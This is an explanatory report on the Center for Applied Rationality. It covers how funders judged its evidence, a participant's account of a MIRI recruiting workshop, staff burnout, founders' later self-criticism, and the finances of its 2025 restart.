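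It also left out the psychological measures from 2015. A critic on LessWrong objected in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* that CFAR now relied on people's own accounts of how a workshop had changed them, which are less reliable than asking people before and after the workshop what they are currently like. Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting the older measures but wanted the report to focus on alumni's effect on the world. He regarded the standard scales mostly as a sanity check. Detecting any change through the noise took data from several workshops, and even then nobody could tell which class had caused it.

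A rise in conscientiousness doesn't show that anyone will do good alignment research. Participants who described changing careers after a workshop might have done so without it. A comparison group would have helped with both problems.

CFAR did have quick feedback on whether people enjoyed the workshops. It told supporters that participants in the July 2019 mainline workshop gave an average of 9.6 out of 10 when asked if they were glad they came. That December, CFAR promised a document with its impact data, planned to hire someone to help Keys analyze more of it, and said it was forming an outside advisory board that would publish reports on CFAR's progress. A few months later, the pandemic stopped the workshops.

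### How did funders read the evidence?

When Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016, it said that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected, and that it had seen only limited improvement in two years, with the possible exception of MSFP. Open Philanthropy gave the money partly to fix these problems. About $720,000 was for organizational improvements such as higher salaries and outsourced accounting, and only $100,000 was for workshop scholarships.

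It argued in CFAR's favor that the workshops plausibly brought talented people into important work, citing the Future of Life Institute, MSFP's success at finding researchers for MIRI, and a money-transfer startup whose founder credited CFAR. It also raised the concern that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in machine learning, whose usefulness it described as very uncertain.

When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI to recruit might be quite valuable. It then evaluated MIRI itself, and by the time it published its reasons for the grant, its estimate of that value was "substantially lower", though still very uncertain. Even if someone certainly became a researcher because of CFAR, the donor gains only as much as that person's research is worth. CFAR acknowledged this in 2019, saying that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI and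 that anyone who thought little of MIRI's work should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact accordingly.

Open Philanthropy had said it would probably renew its support if CFAR met its milestones, which included publishing data on changes in alumni's plans. It renewed in January 2018, after the impact report came out, but two years later it gave CFAR only an exit grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, relied more on personal judgment. In *April 2019* (2019), the fund's list of grants and the reasons for them, Oliver Habryka explained why he had recommended $150,000 for CFAR. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. He thought the introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past by recruiting people, making some of them more effective, and spreading shared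 norms of good reasoning. He cared most about the norms, partly because the early arguments for AI risk were hard to test by experiment, so people had to be able to assess them in other ways.

Habryka was less sure about the future. The founders and many early staff had left or stepped back, and the remaining staff seemed to him less excited about the introductory workshops and less focused on finding the truth. He still recommended the grant, partly because CFAR had held no fundraiser the previous fall and might otherwise have had to lay people off.

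He also expected MIRI to pay for AIRCS in any case, so a donation to CFAR would affect the mainline workshops more. If he was right, a donor in 2019 could not have counted on producing researchers at the average cost in the table, because extra money would have gone largely to programs with much weaker evidence of producing any.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) recommends another $150,000 for CFAR, which a private donor paid instead of the fund. By then Habryka thought CFAR was unusually hard to judge from outside, and he was mostly relying on his trust in its decisions. He didn't expect his reasons for that trust to convince other people.

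## What did participants, staff and CFAR itself conclude later?

CFAR's career counts covered people who went into AI safety. One of the most detailed accounts of AIRCS comes from someone who didn't.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur Milchior, a logician living in France, applied to MIRI after its recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, urged software engineers in effective altruism to do so. In *AIRCS Workshop* (2020), Milchior recalls telling his interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work mattered. MIRI still paid him for a two-day programming test and brought him to California for an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to hire him.

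Much of the four days had nothing to do with AI. The guests practiced CFAR's techniques on personal problems and spent hours "circling", a group exercise in which people try to put their feelings into words. Milchior's most pressing problem was that he needed a job, and the instructor helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. The event was, for him, part of a job interview, and on the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about it while he was still waiting for an answer about the job.

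Milchior also held back some of his doubts, which counts more against the training route. In one talk, Shlegeris compared the computing power needed to simulate brains with what computers can now do, and asked the guests what was wrong with the argument because he wanted to hear disagreement. Milchior thought it made no sense, since having the hardware doesn't make the programs work. He gave a narrower answer, partly because he found the full one hard to put into words and partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment". He also stopped himself from asking what MIRI's developers would do.

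Half a week later MIRI turned him down. He still didn't know what he could do about alignment, or why the staff thought there was even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life within a century.

Shlegeris replied that Milchior was very smart, that inviting him had been a gamble, and that the workshop had indeed decided the matter. He agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Salamon answered that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that she considered it a good outcome if someone realized AI safety didn't suit them.

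This was one person's experience, and another commenter thought it was harder on him than on most. Milchior was glad he went, and MIRI linked to his review in its newsletter. But anyone who came to AIRCS hoping for a job at MIRI had the same reason to keep quiet.

### What it cost the staff

By the end of 2019, 13 long-term employees had left CFAR, and five of them said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. According to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), staff spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. That left little time for their families or for getting better at their jobs. CFAR was considering three-month sprints, each followed by a month's sabbatical.

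When a reader suggested hiring more operations staff, a former employee replied that the number of staff had little to do with the problem. The former employee had replaced someone who burned out, and was also "fairly burnt" when leaving three years later.

In CFAR's December 2025 appeal, Salamon compared the instructors of those years to a traveling band, often exhausted and always due on stage. Many had worked more than 60 hours a week. She also regretted some of the ways they had used CFAR's techniques on one another. She thinks the techniques are fine when people choose them freely, but "iffy at best" when someone who cares about a project uses them to get a colleague to work harder on it.

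None of this shows up in an estimate of dollars per researcher. The staff bore much of the cost, and CFAR lost experienced teachers.

### What became of MIRI's plans?

The value of the AIRCS graduates MIRI hired also depends on what MIRI did next. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that the institute's strategy has "changed significantly" since 2019. Its technical governance team now lists research projects on how governments could monitor chip production if an international agreement halted AI progress, and on what legal powers a US president has to intervene in AI development.

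That is very different from the programming and mathematics AIRCS recruited for. The recruits may have taken their skills elsewhere, and MIRI may have learned something from their work. But a donor who paid for a MIRI recruit in 2019 was relying on a plan that MIRI has since changed.

### Why did the "art of rationality" stall?

CFAR had hoped to develop methods to help people make progress on difficult questions, including AI risk. In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why it hadn't got further. She called her explanation guesswork and had not consulted most of her former colleagues.

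Many of the later conclusions concern how CFAR chose what to teach. CFAR kept a class if the instructors found it convincing and the students liked it and seemed to change in ways the staff approved of. It seldom checked whether the class helped anyone with a problem in the outside world. Such checks are slow and often disappointing, so an instructor who skips them will produce popular classes faster.

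Salamon had expected the guests' own goals to provide the check. But someone who wants to do well in graduate school or speak better in public can often get quick signs of progress by becoming more persuasive or by persuading themselves, neither of which requires more accurate beliefs. She thought mathematics, programming and woodworking were better tests because the results depend less on what anyone thinks.

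AI safety might also have been a good test, and it was certainly a strong motive for Salamon. But nobody could find out within a useful time whether a class had made AI safer, while staff could see almost at once whether it had moved people toward a career in AI safety or made them more likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believes that these signals shaped what she taught, even though she was sincerely trying to help people think rather than persuade them.

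Her main example is "internal double crux", in which a person holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they expect to happen. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They may accept that a proof is valid and still keep questioning the theorem until they see why it has to be true. She led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk is real. It was prominent at AIRCS and MSFP largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

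In hindsight she thinks the more verbal side of the mind often overpowered the other, even when the verbal side was wrong. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After an internal double crux session with her, he was no longer very worried about burning out, so he went back to the work. He burned out again about a year later.

Salamon has several such stories. They make the career counts harder to interpret, because someone who talked himself into AI safety against his better judgment would have counted as a success, at least until he quit. The stories don't show how often the technique misled people.

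She also tried to make the AIRCS workshops impressive. Much of MIRI's research was secret, and she reasoned that guests needed some other way to judge how well its people thought. So she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept her own opinions to herself when they differed from MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. This seems to conflict with her 2016 rule that CFAR shouldn't use methods that would work less well if people knew about them. Milchior, meanwhile, was hiding his own doubts from the staff.

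She named two further dangers, which she thinks most self-help movements have run into. The first is that people who change how their mind works also change the faculties they would need to notice a mistake. She had heard from several adults who decided as children never to get angry, but had only cut themselves off from their anger. The second is that if a group believes certain people can fix others' psychological "bugs", and that any reluctance to serve the cause is probably a bug, those people gain a dangerous kind of power.

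Salamon still thinks the mainline workshops did many people real good, through the classes and the friends they made. The programs for researchers also sometimes provided the outside test that CFAR otherwise lacked. A class on "Focusing", which teaches people to attend to vague hunches before putting them into words, gained credibility because it had helped with research. Salamon recalls that the programmer Edward Kmett used it to make a small breakthrough on a problem he had been stuck on for a while.

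### Why CFAR stopped asking for money to reduce AI risk

By December 2025, Salamon was more troubled by how CFAR had treated people. She had been scared about AI all the time. She had mostly been interested in guests with mathematical or programming talent who thought the way MIRI did, or who might donate or help organize the community. She had been too tired to care much about what the others could do. The instructors had also claimed more authority than she now thinks they deserved, and many guests had arrived expecting someone to make them more rational.

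The same habits affected how she dealt with critics. When someone argued in public that CFAR should do something differently, she felt she had to adopt the idea, refute it, or keep such people from objecting next time, for example "by withholding information about our workings". This admission is uncomfortable because CFAR's donors relied heavily on its own reports. Some of those reports were frank, but an outsider couldn't know what CFAR had chosen not to publish.

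The appeal sets out a new rule: "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring". This means that people who work for CFAR, give it money or agree to try an odd mental exercise should each have their own reasons to think that doing so is worthwhile, and should be able to see how it turns out. Salamon compares this to chess, where your opponent will show you what was wrong with your thinking if you play the moves that seem good to you, but you may lose just as badly and learn less if you play moves that a friend recommends.

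She also worries that guests who get used to doing strange things with their minds because an instructor says it will "help with AI risk somehow" may later do the same for a cult leader.

Under the rule, staff should not be worse off for working at CFAR (all the instructors now work there very part-time), and guests should try a habit only if it makes sense to them. The rule allows CFAR to make mistakes that hurt people, as long as it learns from them and doesn't come to depend on them. If CFAR can't follow the rule, Salamon plans to find a way for it to do so or close it down.

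A promise to reduce AI risk fails this test, because a donor can't observe whether a workshop made a catastrophe less likely. CFAR therefore no longer makes that promise. It says its work isn't designed to recruit people into AI safety or persuade them to support better AI policies. Salamon is wary of donations from effective altruists who want a proven way to turn money into saved lives. She would rather hear from people whom CFAR has helped, who would feel at home there, or who want the experiment to succeed.

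Salamon wrote that her motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". She hopes that a culture of checking results for oneself might make rationalists less inclined to help AI companies, but calls this "only a hope".

A donor can accept all of this criticism without adopting the rule. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that was prevented, so anyone who applied the rule strictly would have to stop funding most work on existential risk. Salamon doesn't ask for that. She calls effective altruism "an excellent way to donate", and she is saying that this kind of donation should go somewhere else.

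### Should CFAR have restarted at all?

CFAR announced its return in September 2025, after a small trial workshop in June. The sharpest objection came from Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019, served as its curriculum director and wrote its handbook. He commented on the announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going.

Sabien argued that workshop participants are vulnerable because they spend days away from home questioning their goals and habits under instructors with higher status. He had come to believe that some of the staff didn't reliably put participants' interests first and had agendas they often kept to themselves. The old workshops, he wrote, were "in a crucial way not even trying to be" adequately careful. He thought this had been no problem for at least 95% of participants, but he didn't want anyone he loved to be among the rest.

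Sabien named no one and described no incidents, saying he didn't want to tear the social fabric needlessly. Another commenter objected that without specifics, readers couldn't check his claims and CFAR couldn't respond to them. Sabien had not dealt with CFAR since 2019, and he made no confident prediction about the new workshops.

Even so, his account of the past is close to Salamon's, though they disagree about whether CFAR has changed. Sabien gives little weight to people who say they used to manipulate others and have now stopped, especially if they have already tried to fix the problem several times and failed in new ways. Salamon reports that she felt relaxed around the guests in November 2025 and that another instructor liked them for the first time. That instructor, Jack Carroll, later explained that he had always basically liked the guests but had felt pressure to act like someone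 with impressive skills.

An exercise called Questing offers slightly firmer evidence. Guests took ten-minute turns working on whatever they liked while a partner helped as directed. Similar exercises used to leave many people feeling hurried or even attacked, but this one was the most popular activity of the workshop. Popularity alone proves little, since guests also gave high ratings in 2019, during the period Salamon now criticizes.

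Most of the people Salamon heard from welcomed the restart, including the former instructors Adam Scholl and Lauren Lee (now Renshin). Several old friends and colleagues quietly told her they weren't sure it was a good idea. Another former instructor, Leah, was glad to see CFAR experimenting again. She used to describe her job there as teaching "defensive driving for your brain", and said she hadn't done it to reduce existential risk.

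Others asked what the new CFAR adds. A participant in a 2018 workshop run with MIRI had come to believe that emotional blocks cause most bad decisions, and listed half a dozen other retreats that try to remove them. Salamon answered that those groups are much worse than CFAR at reasoning carefully about what is true, and that she is betting on combining such reasoning with emotional work. A new donor thought CFAR was neglecting AI tools, which can already make rough estimates and might help mediate disagreements much as double crux does.

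### The restart in numbers

The new workshops are about two-thirds old material and one-third new, and cost between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income. The November 2025 workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR had roughly $129,000 on hand that December, enough for about four months. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, which it thought would carry it comfortably through 2026.

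| Expected in 2026 | Net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue, after rental income and savings | $20,000–50,000 |
| Four mainline workshops | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Total | about $248,000–278,000 |

After spending its $129,000, CFAR would have been about $119,000 to $149,000 short, close to the basic target. About half of the total would have covered workshop losses, a subsidy of around $1,300 per guest with 25 guests at each of the four workshops.

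The fundraiser fell short. CFAR had expected to run four workshops during the year, but its page on the donation platform Manifund lists one in January 2026 and the next in September. CFAR said all the donations had gone to pay staff working on new workshops.

Larger donors have mattered more. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $150,000 and a private donor gave $166,000. The fund had also backed CFAR in 2019, so some of the money still comes from earlier supporters, even though CFAR no longer gives the same reason to donate.

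CFAR could cover a few years' expenses by selling its venue in Bodega Bay, but would prefer not to. If CFAR can't cover its costs under the new approach, Salamon intends to close the organization rather than return to the old approach.

### What else could the money do?

MIRI also held a fundraiser in December 2025, its first in six years. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This fell short of its $6 million goal, but an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says it is now in a very strong financial position for the next few years. A $20,000 gift would hardly be noticeable at MIRI, but it would cover most of CFAR's loss on a workshop like the one in November.

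Donors who want more alignment researchers can also fund programs closer to AIRCS's purpose, such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), where participants work on a research project under an experienced researcher. The mentor can judge the quality of the research, which is the kind of outside check that Salamon says CFAR's classes mostly lacked. Participants also learn what the job involves by doing it, whereas Milchior was still wondering about this after going home. These programs still face the problem of counterfactuals, since many participants might have entered the field without them.
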